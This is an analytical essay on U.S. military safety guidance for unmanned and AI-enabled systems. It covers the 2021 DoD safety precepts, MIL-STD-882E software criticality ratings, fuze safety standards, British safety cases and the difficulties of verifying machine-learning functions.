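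In the table below, a gap counts as closed if precepts cover it and the appendices give designers something definite to build. It counts as partly closed if an important piece is missing or contradictory, and as only discussed if the guide describes the problem but gives no way to solve it.

| Gap found in 2015 | Main 2021 precepts | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | None (glossary) | Partly closed | Most of the terms listed in 2015; one meaning for "safe state" |
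| Human control | PSP-5, OSP-8, OSP-9, OSP-10, DSP-14 | Partly closed | A firm right to take over or abort; a clear rule on AI and firing |
| Switchable autonomy | PSP-6, OSP-11 | Partly closed | A design precept; a practical way to check every combination |
| Fail-safe behavior | PSP-8, DSP-7, DSP-8, DSP-10, DSP-11 | Closed | Nothing major for failures that the system can detect |
| Verification | DSP-13 | Only discussed | An accepted process for AI |
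| Artificial intelligence | PSP-9, OSP-6, DSP-9, DSP-13 | Partly closed | A method for analyzing learned functions; a consistent rule on learning during missions |

The Department of Defense's guidance is most thorough on fail-safe behavior. It includes a precept on moving to a preset safe state, and its appendices add advice that an engineer could easily turn into a specification. A system should store safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. It should be able to distinguish a planned loss of communication from an unexpected one. If a vehicle ignores a command that sends its whole group to a safe state, the operator must be able to abort that vehicle individually. Designers should also include redundant preset responses to failure, which partly covers cases where the first response doesn't work.

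All of this depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. A memory check or a communications timer would not catch a classifier that labels a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence. That problem falls under verification and artificial intelligence, where the guide is much weaker.

**Human control.** The 2021 guide's treatment of weapons is a clear improvement. Under precept DSP-14, an autonomous system should select and engage only targets that an authorized human has defined in advance. The appendix adds that a human's approval of a target should expire after a time that suits the mission. More generally, the Department of Defense wrote that a system should never override human control or a human request to regain it.

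The guide is less clear about whether AI may fire. One appendix entry states that AI functionality cannot control the systems that release weapons, and another says that the controls for engaging and firing should not be AI controlled. But precept OSP-8 allows firing with the consent of a control entity, which can be software, under criteria that the operator has set or verified. These passages are compatible if the consenting software is conventional rather than AI. This is hard to judge because the guide's definition of AI covers software that can recognize patterns, reason or plan, and much conventional targeting software does at least one of these.

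The 2015 objection still largely applies to functions other than weapons. Where human approval or supervision is not feasible, the department suggests that programs consider software checks that keep an autonomous function within limits. Software can therefore still take complete control of a function such as steering. The department advised designers of systems with many vehicles per operator to minimize the operator's tasks and put the critical ones first, but it did not say how many vehicles one person can supervise or how to determine that number.

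**Definitions.** The definitions section shrank from 27 pages in 2007 to three in 2021. It gained some useful entries, such as "control entity" and "learning mode", in which a system changes its own knowledge or decision logic. But it includes only one of the eight terms the reviewers wanted in 2015, "semi-autonomous". Another, "cognitive autonomy", appears unexplained in an appendix. The seven-step definition of positive control is also gone, although precept OSP-12 calls for "positive and active control" while one operator hands a system to another.

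The Department of Defense also gave "safe state" two meanings. In the main text, it means a state with an acceptable level of risk for the task and surroundings, as it did in 2007. In the glossary, it means a state in which the system cannot harm humans or other entities. An armed drone over its target could meet the first definition but never the second. Several precepts call for designers to put the system in a safe state when something goes wrong, so a contractor and a tester who relied on different definitions could disagree about whether the same drone had passed.

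The definition of "verification" also changed. In 2007 it meant checking that a product meets its requirements. The 2021 glossary uses "validation" for nearly that task and defines verification as checking that the system matches the user's description and specifications. Engineers will probably keep using the words as they always have, but the change is unfortunate in a document meant to settle the vocabulary.

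**Switchable autonomy.** Under precept PSP-6, the program office should ensure that turning autonomous functions on and off does not compromise anything important for safety. In the Department of Defense's example, someone removes the remote-control function from a drone that no longer needs it, and this also removes the software that checks all incoming messages. A corrupted message then gets through and the drone fails.

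The remedy is demanding because the program must assess the safety-significant functions for "every combination" of functions and capabilities. If each of n functions can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten functions give 1,024 and 20 give more than a million. At one combination an hour, testers working around the clock would need about six weeks for ten functions and about 120 years for 20. The guide mentions switching functions in groups, which would greatly reduce the testing, since five groups have only 32 combinations, but the department did not make this connection. The reviewers had asked for a new design precept on the subject. The department instead wrote a programmatic precept, which tells the program office to prevent the problem but does not specify how to design the system to do so.

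**Artificial intelligence.** Under Precept PSP-9, the program office should ensure the safe use of software with unpredictable behavior. According to the precept's appendix entry, programs should assess the risk using their "best efforts" at understanding how much the behavior varies, but neither passage gives a method. The Department of Defense's guidance on containing AI is more helpful than its guidance on analyzing it. In one example, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks on a different processor from the unpredictable navigation software. An engineer could build that, and a tester could check that the vehicle stays upright when the navigation software commands a turn that is too sharp.

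The department also wants programs to document the conditions that a system is designed for and to tell operators when they are using it outside those conditions. This would be useful for a perception system facing unfamiliar objects, or for a missile defense system in a war with few missiles, but it only works if somebody notices that the conditions have changed.

The 2021 guide no longer includes a 2007 rule that safety-critical software must contain only the functionality its designers required and intended. It is hard to see how a large neural network could satisfy that rule, since engineers cannot list everything it has learned in training. The 2021 guide instead has a precept on separating safety-significant software from other software. The department did not explain the change. It may have been realistic, but the old rule would have kept many learned functions out of safety-critical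 roles.

The guide contradicts itself on learning in the field. The department first wrote that a system must not be able to act on newly learned behavior until someone has validated it. Later in the same discussion, it allowed a system to learn and change its behavior during a mission if the expected benefit justifies the risk of using unvalidated logic. Precept DSP-13 forbids unvalidated behavior only where it would affect safety. Programs can follow that rule only if they can tell in advance which new behaviors affect safety. People could easily misjudge this, as the guard vehicle that learned to ignore movement at a gate shows.

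The Department of Defense stated that an accepted process for verifying and validating AI was outside the scope of the guide, and that the precepts create no requirements for how to carry out tests. It considered the existing levels of rigor sufficient "for now" but likely to become insufficient as autonomous software grows, and it warned that a shortfall could leave a program unable to certify its software.

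DSP-13, for example, requires validation of new behavior before use, and the appendix calls for the "appropriate level" of validation. There is no accepted process to refer to, so each program has to work out what level is appropriate and then persuade a safety board to accept its choice.

The department also became more optimistic about the problem between the draft and the final guide. Demmick and Fornoff label machine learning "Non-Verifiable" in a chart. The corresponding column of the 2021 chart covers artificial intelligence in general and is labeled "Partially Verifiable". The category is broader, so the labels do not conflict directly, but the guide describes no new technique that would justify the better rating.

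### From "shall" to "should"

The wording of the precepts softened as their number grew. In 2007 the Department of Defense used "shall" in 28 of the 30 precepts. The 2018 draft still used "shall" or "must" in many places, and Demmick and Fornoff said its precepts "must be followed". The 2021 guide uses "should" in all 36.

The change has little legal effect, because a guide cannot bind anyone whichever verb it uses. The department explained in 2007 that its choice between the two words reflected how concerned the safety community was about each point. Readers did not learn much from this, because 28 precepts were marked as the more serious kind, but the 2021 guide does not rank the precepts at all. It uses the same verb for the precept that a system should not fire by accident and the precept that different systems should have similar controls.

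The qualifiers matter more. In the 2018 draft, the operator "must" be able to abort the mission, and "shall" take full control on noticing unsafe behavior. In the final guide, the operator should be able to abort "if appropriate and feasible" and to take control "as appropriate and feasible". Nobody defined "appropriate" or "feasible". Some flexibility is reasonable because an operator cannot take over an underwater vehicle that is out of contact, and the Department of Defense acknowledged that such situations exist. The 2007 version of the abort precept also contained the words "if possible". But a program can now call an expensive abort function infeasible and still claim to follow the operational precept.

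Another precept, DSP-8, makes this harder to justify because it calls for an abort function without qualification. Programs should document any departure from a precept and give an engineering reason, and the official who accepts the risk should review how much risk the departure adds. A program without an abort function would therefore comply with one precept but would be expected to justify its departure from the other. This review procedure gives the guide most of its practical force, although it is only a recommendation. The next section covers why the department preferred general and flexible wording.

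The rule on two firing messages, for example, was a precept in 2007 but not in the 2018 draft. In the 2021 guide, the Department of Defense moved it to the points to consider under DSP-4, on unintended firing, and DSP-10, on single failures. The department kept the content almost unchanged, including the ambiguous sentence about messages from the launching platform, but now recommends two independent messages for all safety-significant commands, not just for firing.

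However, programs only have to account for departures from the precepts themselves. A program whose system fires on a single message could argue that it prevents unintended firing by other means, and so has no departure to record. In 2007, the same program would have had to explain why it had not followed a precept.

The broader version of the rule would have been useful in California in 2025, when a message sent by mistake disabled the safety lock on an unmanned boat that was still under tow. If unlocking the autonomy mode had required two separate actions in a fixed order, the mistaken message alone would probably not have unlocked it. This advice had been public for more than three years, but the Navy has not said whether the boat's developers used the guide, so the accident is not evidence that the guide failed.

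### The standard behind the guides

Both guides supplement MIL-STD-882, which has more authority. The 2007 guide lists the 2000 edition among its references, and the 2021 guide builds on the current 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, a listing in an online archive of military standards, reproduces the rule that the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory when a contract calls for it. If the standard contained a method for analyzing learned software, contractors would have to consider it, which they don't have to do with a guide.

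The standard rates software by how much authority it has over hazards, but it has no guidance on AI or machine learning. Green (2023) pointed this out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a defense-industry conference presentation given in a personal capacity, and described an attempt to fix it. In January 2021 the Air Force's materiel command, which maintains the standard, drafted a new version called MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter said that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software and that the existing guidance was "woefully lacking" on AI. The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but the hardest part, a scale for rating how critical an AI function is, remained unfinished.

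In February 2021, a month after the date of the draft, officials decided to set up a working group to look into whether the department should have its own standard at all. US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group found 31 possible replacements and set ten conditions that a replacement had to meet. Only one candidate, an industry standard from SAE International, looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the SAE standard did not require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it.

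Senior standardization officials still wanted the group to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write something suitable. They also asked for a list of the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The search for a replacement had lasted almost two years, and none of that work dealt specifically with autonomy.

The department amended the standard on September 27, 2023, mainly to add the protection of civilians under a plan that the defense secretary had approved the year before. The amendment also rewrote the general section in contractually binding language. None of the changes Hales listed concerns autonomy or AI. The amendment shows that the department can revise the standard within months when a senior official sets a deadline, as happened with the civilian harm plan.

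The working group's technical team started on the list of gaps in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months, but it took longer. In October 2024, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported 62 gaps, which voting members were to discuss in a series of review meetings. It did not break the total down by topic, so the number that concern autonomy is unknown. At least one probably does, because the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is one of the specialist groups advising on the work. According to Green, the updates under consideration in August 2023 included level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a handbook on machine learning.

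No revision seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated May 1, still refers to MIL-STD-882E. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*, a commercial listing, shows revision E with its 2023 change as current. EverySpec also lists revision E as active, but this is weaker evidence because its list of versions omits the 2023 change. The Department of Defense still says the working group is updating the standard.

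If the group recommends keeping the standard and senior officials agree, the Air Force will prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then decide what to leave for a later version, MIL-STD-882G. DeLuca and Vega gave no dates for either version and did not say which would deal with AI.

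## Why the guidance stays general, and whether it should

There are six plausible reasons why the safety precepts are so general. The slow revision of MIL-STD-882 isn't one of them, because the precepts were already general in 2007. Some of the six are supported by the authors' own statements and others mostly by inference. Better drafting could overcome all but one.

### What made the precepts general

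The best-documented reason is that the drafters wanted general precepts. In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense called them "intentionally general and not prescriptive in nature". The choice came partly from Pentagon officials, who had "emphasized guidance vice direction", meaning advice instead of orders, according to *Safety of Unmanned Systems* (Kratovil, 2006), a Navy briefing on the draft guide. The drafters also wanted to preserve program managers' flexibility. One slide in the briefing has the words "OSD Policy ?" above the precepts (OSD is the defense secretary's office), so officials may not yet have decided whether to make them binding.

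The guide also had to cover air, land and sea. The work began with robotic projects, and the Pentagon then extended it to all unmanned systems. Many precise rules that suit one type of vehicle don't suit another. For example, a small truck can brake to a stop when it loses its radio link, but a fixed-wing drone that stopped in midair would fall, and a submarine may be out of contact for most of its mission.

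Breadth is only part of the explanation, though, because the guide also has a precise rule that works on any armed vehicle, which is that firing requires two independent messages. Kratovil's draft of this rule was clearer than the published version. Its example, "messages shall not originate within a launcher platform", suggests that neither message may come from the vehicle. The final guide replaced this with the ambiguous "Both messages should not originate", a change that the variety of vehicles can't have required.

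Technology also changes faster than standards. There is good evidence of this for fuzes, the devices that control when a munition explodes. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, report that the current US standard for hand-placed explosives dates from 1998 and the one for launch ignition systems from 2002, and that both are under revision. The main fuze standard took more than five years to get from a public preview of its new requirements, in May 2012, to publication in August 2017. A rule written around one type of radio or processor could be obsolete before it was published. But the fuze standard still contains many precise limits, so slow revision is a reason to avoid naming particular technologies, not a reason to avoid limits altogether.

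A guide doesn't bind contractors until someone writes its content into a contract. This is probably a better explanation of why vague wording persists than of how it arose. A guide can leave every number open, and each program then has to settle the numbers while it negotiates price and schedule. No author is on record as having left out a limit for this reason.

The lack of an accepted method for verifying learned behavior is the obstacle that better drafting can't remove. Suppose a requirement allowed a classifier to mistake an ambulance for a military truck at most once in 100,000 sightings. That limit would mean little if testers had no accepted way to establish the error rate in conditions they had not sampled. Hall (2017) conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators were finding it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adversary that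 adapts. But the lack of a method can't be the main reason for the wording of the 2007 guide, which barely covered learning. Nor does it justify vagueness about abort commands or lost-link timers, which engineers know how to test.

Finally, several offices share responsibility. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who analyzed autonomy programs for the Joint Staff, wrote that guidance on autonomy came from many sources, including a directive on autonomy in weapons and the department's roadmaps for unmanned systems. Other organizations worked on lost communications and collision avoidance. A safety office might well hesitate to set a pass mark that a test office would have to measure and pay for. That is a guess, and fuzes are a counterexample. The Army, Navy and Air Force have separate fuze safety boards, yet all three apply the same specific standard, which a joint working group maintains.

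### A standard with numbers

That standard is MIL-STD-1316. Edition F (2017) is current, and work on edition G has started. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) reproduces the foreword, which makes the safety and arming requirements "mandatory fundamental elements" of fuze design and procurement.

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the standard while it was still a draft. The draft required at least two independent safety features and told designers to minimize the chance that one cause would defeat both. It also barred a fuze from arming until it had sensed conditions that occur during and after launch. In an artillery shell, for example, one lock might open under the acceleration of firing and another under the shell's spin. If the shell falls off a truck, the jolt might open the first lock, but the second should hold.

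The standard also limits how often a fuze may arm or go off too early. Redington (2024) lists the limits for launched munitions in *Proving Fuze Safety*, an Army briefing.

| Stage | Acceptable probability of arming | Acceptable probability of going off |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

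Two independent locks can meet the strictest limit, one failure in a million, with ordinary parts. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. But locks that share a weakness can lose much of this benefit. If one fuze in 10,000 has a corroded part that disables both locks, the probability of failure rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

According to Redington, the Army's fuze safety board tells engineers to assume a software failure probability of around 100%. A design can still pass if another feature, such as a mechanical lock, keeps the overall probability within the limit, so engineers don't have to prove that the software works.

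This avoids the verification problem, but it depends on having a safe state that needs no software. A fuze that never arms is a dud, which is usually safer for the people who launched it. A truck on a busy road has no such state because something always has to steer it, so engineers can't assume that its steering software always fails and rely on a lock instead. The fuze method would therefore suit a drone's weapon release much better than its navigation.

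The numbers are also less objective than they look. Engineers calculate the probability of premature arming from assumed failure rates for the parts. Redington lists "conservative engineering judgment" among the sources for those rates and notes that no single standard fully explains how to do the calculation. Even so, a reviewer can more easily challenge an assumption that a switch fails once in 10,000 operations than a claim that a design is "adequate".

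### British safety cases and NATO criteria

The British approach also starts from general goals, but the contractor must show that the design meets them. Defence Standard 00-056, which the Ministry of Defence applies through contracts, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies the same approach to AI.

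The ministry had tried a more prescriptive approach in the 1990s, when its standard 00-55 called for mathematical proofs about safety-critical software. In 2004 the ministry replaced 00-55 with a version of 00-056 built around goals and evidence.

A precept in the 2007 American guide shows why the burden of proof matters. It calls for whoever controls an unmanned system to have "adequate mission information to support safe operations." The 2006 draft had "pertinent" instead of "adequate". The Department of Defense acknowledged in the same 2007 guide that specialists interpret adequate awareness differently.

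Suppose a program assigns six boats to one operator. It could list everything on the operator's screen, call the information adequate, and record that it has followed the precept, without showing that the operator can notice one boat turning toward a pier while another signals for help. Under the British approach, the contractor would have to argue that the operator can do this and supply evidence, perhaps from simulator trials in which two boats fail at once. A reviewer could reject the argument if the trials covered only routine operation.

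A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006 a British Nimrod, a crewed surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The method therefore depends on reviewers willing to reject a weak argument. For a learned function, they also need to understand what the test data can support, and few safety officials have much experience with that.

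NATO's airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones, STANAG 4671, has more specific requirements for lost links. The drone must try to re-establish the link by itself, the crew must get a visible and audible alert, and the flight manual must describe what the drone will do. These requirements are useful and easy to check. But they could be this specific partly because the original edition excluded the hardest cases, drones whose actions the crew cannot predict.

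American airworthiness criteria also require explicit evidence. MIL-HDBK-516D, published in May 2026, gives each criterion a standard and a method of compliance, according to lesliehenry1's post on an aerospace consultancy's website, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. The handbook lists the checks needed before flight testing separately, so program staff can see what they have to show before the first flight.

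### The case for general guidance

The best argument for general guidance is that a poorly chosen numerical limit can do more harm than having none. If the Department of Defense had set a limit of four vehicles per operator in 2007, when it had no data, the limit would have been arbitrary. It might have been too low for slow survey boats and too high for armed aircraft. Programs would have treated it as settled, and correcting it could have taken years. A general objective at least leaves the decision to engineers who know the vehicle and its mission.

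General principles also carry over from one kind of vehicle to another. SAE, an industry standards body, based its guidelines for armed unmanned systems on long experience with weapons on crewed aircraft, and considers the concepts equally applicable to surface and undersea systems.

However, a guide could give a default value, such as one operator per armed vehicle, and let a program depart from it with evidence. The department already recommends that programs document and justify departures from its precepts, so the main change would be to add specific default values.

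Hall offered a different defense in 2017, arguing that the existing reviews already provided safety assurance for every weapon, whether crewed, semi-autonomous or autonomous. On this view, the guidance can stay general because precise requirements are set later for each weapon.

The reviews he described begin before development. The organization that wants an autonomous weapon first decides what the weapon should do and whether the benefit justifies the risk. Officials then compare the planned use with policy and law. Any munition the services might use in joint operations needs a joint safety review. Its safety attributes go into a formal requirements document, along with key performance parameters, which are measurable values the weapon must reach. If the weapon misses a safety threshold, officials may withdraw their approval of the requirement or re-examine the program.

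This argument is serious because a weapon that passes such a process has faced far more scrutiny than the precepts alone would suggest. But Hall's examples don't show that the process would catch unsafe autonomous behavior. He called three performance parameters mandatory for assuring the safety of autonomous weapons: protecting people from hostile action, surviving enemy attack, and exchanging data with other systems. A drone could score well on all three and still fire at a friendly vehicle. His sample thresholds include delivering tracking data within two minutes and keeping data delays under five seconds, but none limits how often the software may choose the wrong target.

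A review also needs a standard to compare the weapon with. Fuze boards can certify that a design complies with MIL-STD-1316, but a board reviewing a learned targeting function has no comparable standard. Hall warned that failing to review the guidance to keep up with new technology could lead to "inadequate safeguards" and unintended engagements.

In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the requirements process at the center of Hall's account. The weapon safety boards remain, but they have less time. Under a July 2025 memo from the defense secretary, they must respond to requests to arm small drones within 30 days, according to Ostar-Exel and Picinic.

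### The case for specific requirements

A short deadline strengthens the case for specific requirements. A board can check within 30 days whether a design has two independent locks, but it would struggle in that time to judge an unfamiliar argument that the design is safe without them.

Specific requirements also make competition fairer. Suppose one bidder includes an independent abort system and another decides that the precept on aborting does not require one. The second bid will probably be cheaper, and the program office may have trouble justifying the higher price of the first. If the contract requires the vehicle to obey an abort command within one second even when its main computer has failed, both bidders have to include the cost of meeting that requirement.

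Manufacturers may object that such rules slow production. In DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026), Ben Harris, who runs the National Armaments Consortium, expected some of them to say this about drone fuzes. But he also wanted a common standard, which he compared to the rail that lets soldiers mount sights and lights on almost any rifle. A shared, approved way to connect many drone designs to several types of munition could save manufacturers work. Harris thought that modifying a system already known to be safe might take 12 months, and that developing a new fuze for a larger munition would be more complicated.

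The more serious objection is that a precise rule may be wrong for a vehicle its writers did not foresee. For example, Lalbahadur's quiz for fuze designers describes a munition whose sensor must register an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. (The quiz treats this proposal as flawed for other reasons, including that the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration directly.) From rest, that would accelerate a munition to about 785 meters per second, more than twice the speed of sound. A small quadcopter could never do this, so its warhead would never arm. If engineers lowered the threshold to match a quadcopter's gentle takeoff, a soldier running with the drone in a backpack might produce a similar signal.

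Unlike an artillery shell, a drone can also return to its crew. The 1998 edition of MIL-STD-1316, which Integrated Publishing reproduces, allowed the action that starts a launch to count as one of the required conditions, but only if it irreversibly committed the munition to launch. A quadcopter's takeoff is reversible, because the operator can land it again with the warhead still attached. A fuze for such a drone has to become safe again before anyone approaches.

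The fuze standard is still useful for drones. The U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* describes a device under development that would meet MIL-STD-1316 and fit munitions for drones. The fuze working group has also written separate guidance for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones that people may recover, and NATO planned to ratify a related standard in September 2026. The remedy for a rule that fit poorly was another specific document with a narrower scope. Writing such a document takes time and expertise, however, and a program with an unusual vehicle may need an answer before it exists.

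Specific rules can also encourage people to stop looking for hazards once they have complied. Redington warns that systems find new ways to fail despite careful analysis, testing and review, and that most of these failures involve human factors. For example, he traced the problem that cut short a 1997 space shuttle flight to a technician who had not followed precise written instructions to cut some strings with scissors.

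The Army is now trying to specify how a weapon connects to a small drone while leaving much of the drone's design open. *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) describes a common design standard, already available to manufacturers, that lets soldiers attach different warheads to different drones. An electronic safety device recognizes which warhead is attached, adjusts its safety and firing settings, and arms in a fixed sequence. Testers can check each of these functions without knowing how the drone navigates or recognizes targets, but these checks don't test whether the drone will recognize the right target.

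## Rating how much authority the software has

Under the American standard MIL-STD-882E, the more authority software has over a hazard, the more analysis and testing its developers must do. This is the only part of the standard that ties autonomy directly to work a contract can require.

Software needs its own method because the ordinary risk matrix relies on probability. Engineers can estimate how often a brake hose fails from the records of thousands of similar ones, but most military software has one application and no such record. The Department of Defense wrote in the standard that finding the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best". For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with its degree of control over the hardware.

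### From functions to tasks

Engineers start with a functional hazard analysis. They list what the system does and ask what would happen if each function failed or operated at the wrong time or out of order. For every function that could contribute to a mishap, they then identify the software that performs it, including software that the developer bought or reused.

Next, they give each of these functions a software control category.

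| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anyone to detect a problem and step in safely before harm occurs |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; in both cases, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazard |
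| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant information |

The standard's names for levels of software authority don't match those in the department's 2021 guide for unmanned systems. In the guide, a person approves a semi-autonomous function's important decisions in advance. In the standard, a semi-autonomous function can act without approval if something has time to stop it, which is closer to what the guide calls supervised autonomy.

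Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap the function could cause. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is how much analysis and testing the software must receive. An index of 1 requires the most, but it does not mean that the design is unacceptable.

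| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

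The method has force because the last column assigns a risk level to skipped work. A program manager who is short of money can leave out the code analysis for a function with an index of 1, but must then record a high risk and ask a more senior official to accept it. The program can't avoid this by arguing that the software will probably work.

These tables are in the mandatory part of the standard, though a military service can formally approve alternatives. According to slides archived by NDIA, the standard doesn't detail the individual tasks or the evidence they should produce. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) provides guidance on the tasks, but contractors have to follow it only if their contract requires it.

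### A supply truck with and without a driver

Suppose an unarmed supply truck travels between two camps at 8 meters per second, or about 29 kilometers per hour. Its obstacle-avoidance software uses cameras to find obstacles and can steer or brake. The hazard is that it misses a person standing in the road 30 meters ahead. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

At first, a safety driver sits in the cab with a pedal that works the brakes directly. The truck's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the deceleration. If the truck is moving at 8 meters per second, the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and the brakes slow it at 4 meters per second squared, it stops after 12 + 8 = 20 meters. The driver has time to step in, so the function belongs in category 2.

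If the program removes the driver and changes nothing else, nobody can step in and the function moves to category 1. How much this changes the required work depends on the possible mishap.

| Worst plausible mishap | With a driver (category 2) | Without a driver (category 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The truck kills a pedestrian | Index 1 | Index 1 |
| The truck destroys a $3 million radar, injuring no one | Index 2 | Index 1 |

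Removing the driver adds a code analysis in the radar example but nothing in the pedestrian example, because a possible death already puts the function at index 1 in either category. When someone could die, then, having a driver does not reduce the software work the matrix requires. This seems sensible, since drivers are sometimes distracted, but it also means that removing the driver from a dangerous vehicle does not automatically add software work, even though the risk has clearly gone up.

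The program could then add a remote supervisor with a video feed and a stop button, and move the function back to category 2. If the video arrives half a second late, the supervisor reacts in 1.5 seconds, and the stop command takes another half second, the truck starts braking after 20 meters and stops after 28, two meters short of the person. But if the supervisor is watching another truck and reacts one second later, the truck hits the person at close to full speed. With that slower reaction, the truck would have to be traveling below about 25 kilometers per hour to stop in time.

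The supervisor may also have nothing to react to, because software that fails to detect a person in the road will not raise an alarm. If the supervisor's screen shows only obstacles the software has detected, it won't show the person either.

The standard has no method for proving that a supervisor has enough time. Its note on displays includes the assumption that the time available to the operator "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which is presumably the reverse of what was intended. A reviewer could still ask for a time budget like the one above, measured with operators who have their normal workload. The Patriot crews of 2003 show why it isn't enough that a person could stop the machine in principle.

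If the supervisor can't react in time, the claim of category 2 is wrong. For the radar, that claim lowers the index from 1 to 2, which lets the program skip the code analysis. For the pedestrian, the program would have to claim category 3 to get the same reduction. It might argue that a person completes each command because the supervisor must press a button every few seconds to keep the truck moving, but category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards, which a button pressed out of habit doesn't provide.

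A wrong claim can also lower the risk rating of a known defect. An advisory appendix to the standard suggests rating software defects by how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. Suppose testers find that the truck often misses people in dark clothing. With no other protection, that defect is rated high. If the program counts intervention by the remote supervisor as a human action, the rating drops to serious, even if the supervisor would usually intervene too late.

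A similar error can occur when a developer reuses software from a crewed vehicle in an unmanned one, because the old rating may have assumed a driver. The department advises engineers to re-evaluate the categories when existing software becomes part of a larger group of connected systems, and removing the driver is at least as good a reason to do so.

### Why the method strains with machine learning

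Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined the rating method on behalf of the Navy's weapons safety office and found no gaps in how it identifies a function's safety significance. The severity, category and index depend on what a function can do, so they are the same whether engineers programmed or trained it.

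The standard's note on category 1 mentions complex software with interacting parallel processors, while the note on category 2 describes moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. A neural network running on a graphics processor could arguably belong in category 1 even with an alert driver aboard. The standard doesn't specify whether complexity or the time to intervene should decide the category.

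The larger difficulty is doing the tasks the index requires. In conventional software, engineers break a safety requirement into smaller ones and trace each to a part of the design and the code. For example, "Stop for people" might become a rule about the size, distance and speed of an object. A learned function may have no such intermediate rules, only millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, also considers AI significantly different from traditional software, especially in its low-level requirements and how to verify them.

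Code analysis is even less useful for a neural network. For functions with an index of 1, Nagy and Sivapragasam mention modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if an object is near and the truck is moving," three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions of this kind. A review could find no faults in that code even if the weights were random numbers rather than the result of careful training.

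Testers also cannot try every input. A black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Testers therefore have to choose a sample and use statistical testing to judge how much it can prove.

After an ordinary software change, engineers can often concentrate on the altered lines and the code that depends on them. But retraining can alter every weight in a network at once, so an improvement in recognizing trucks might make the function worse at recognizing people. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warned that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests. The standard sets the same tasks for new and changed software, but it has no rule for how much of the analysis engineers must repeat after retraining a network.

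Software that only gives advice is a problem of a different kind, because the categories may understate its influence. Imagine a route planner that tells a truck driver that a bridge can carry the load. The driver has no other information and trusts the planner, so in practice the software decides whether the truck crosses. No category quite fits:

- Category 2 covers information on which an operator must act immediately, but the driver may have an hour to decide.
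- Category 3 covers information for critical decisions, but only with several redundant safeguards, which the driver doesn't have.
- Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps, and a collapsing bridge could kill the driver.

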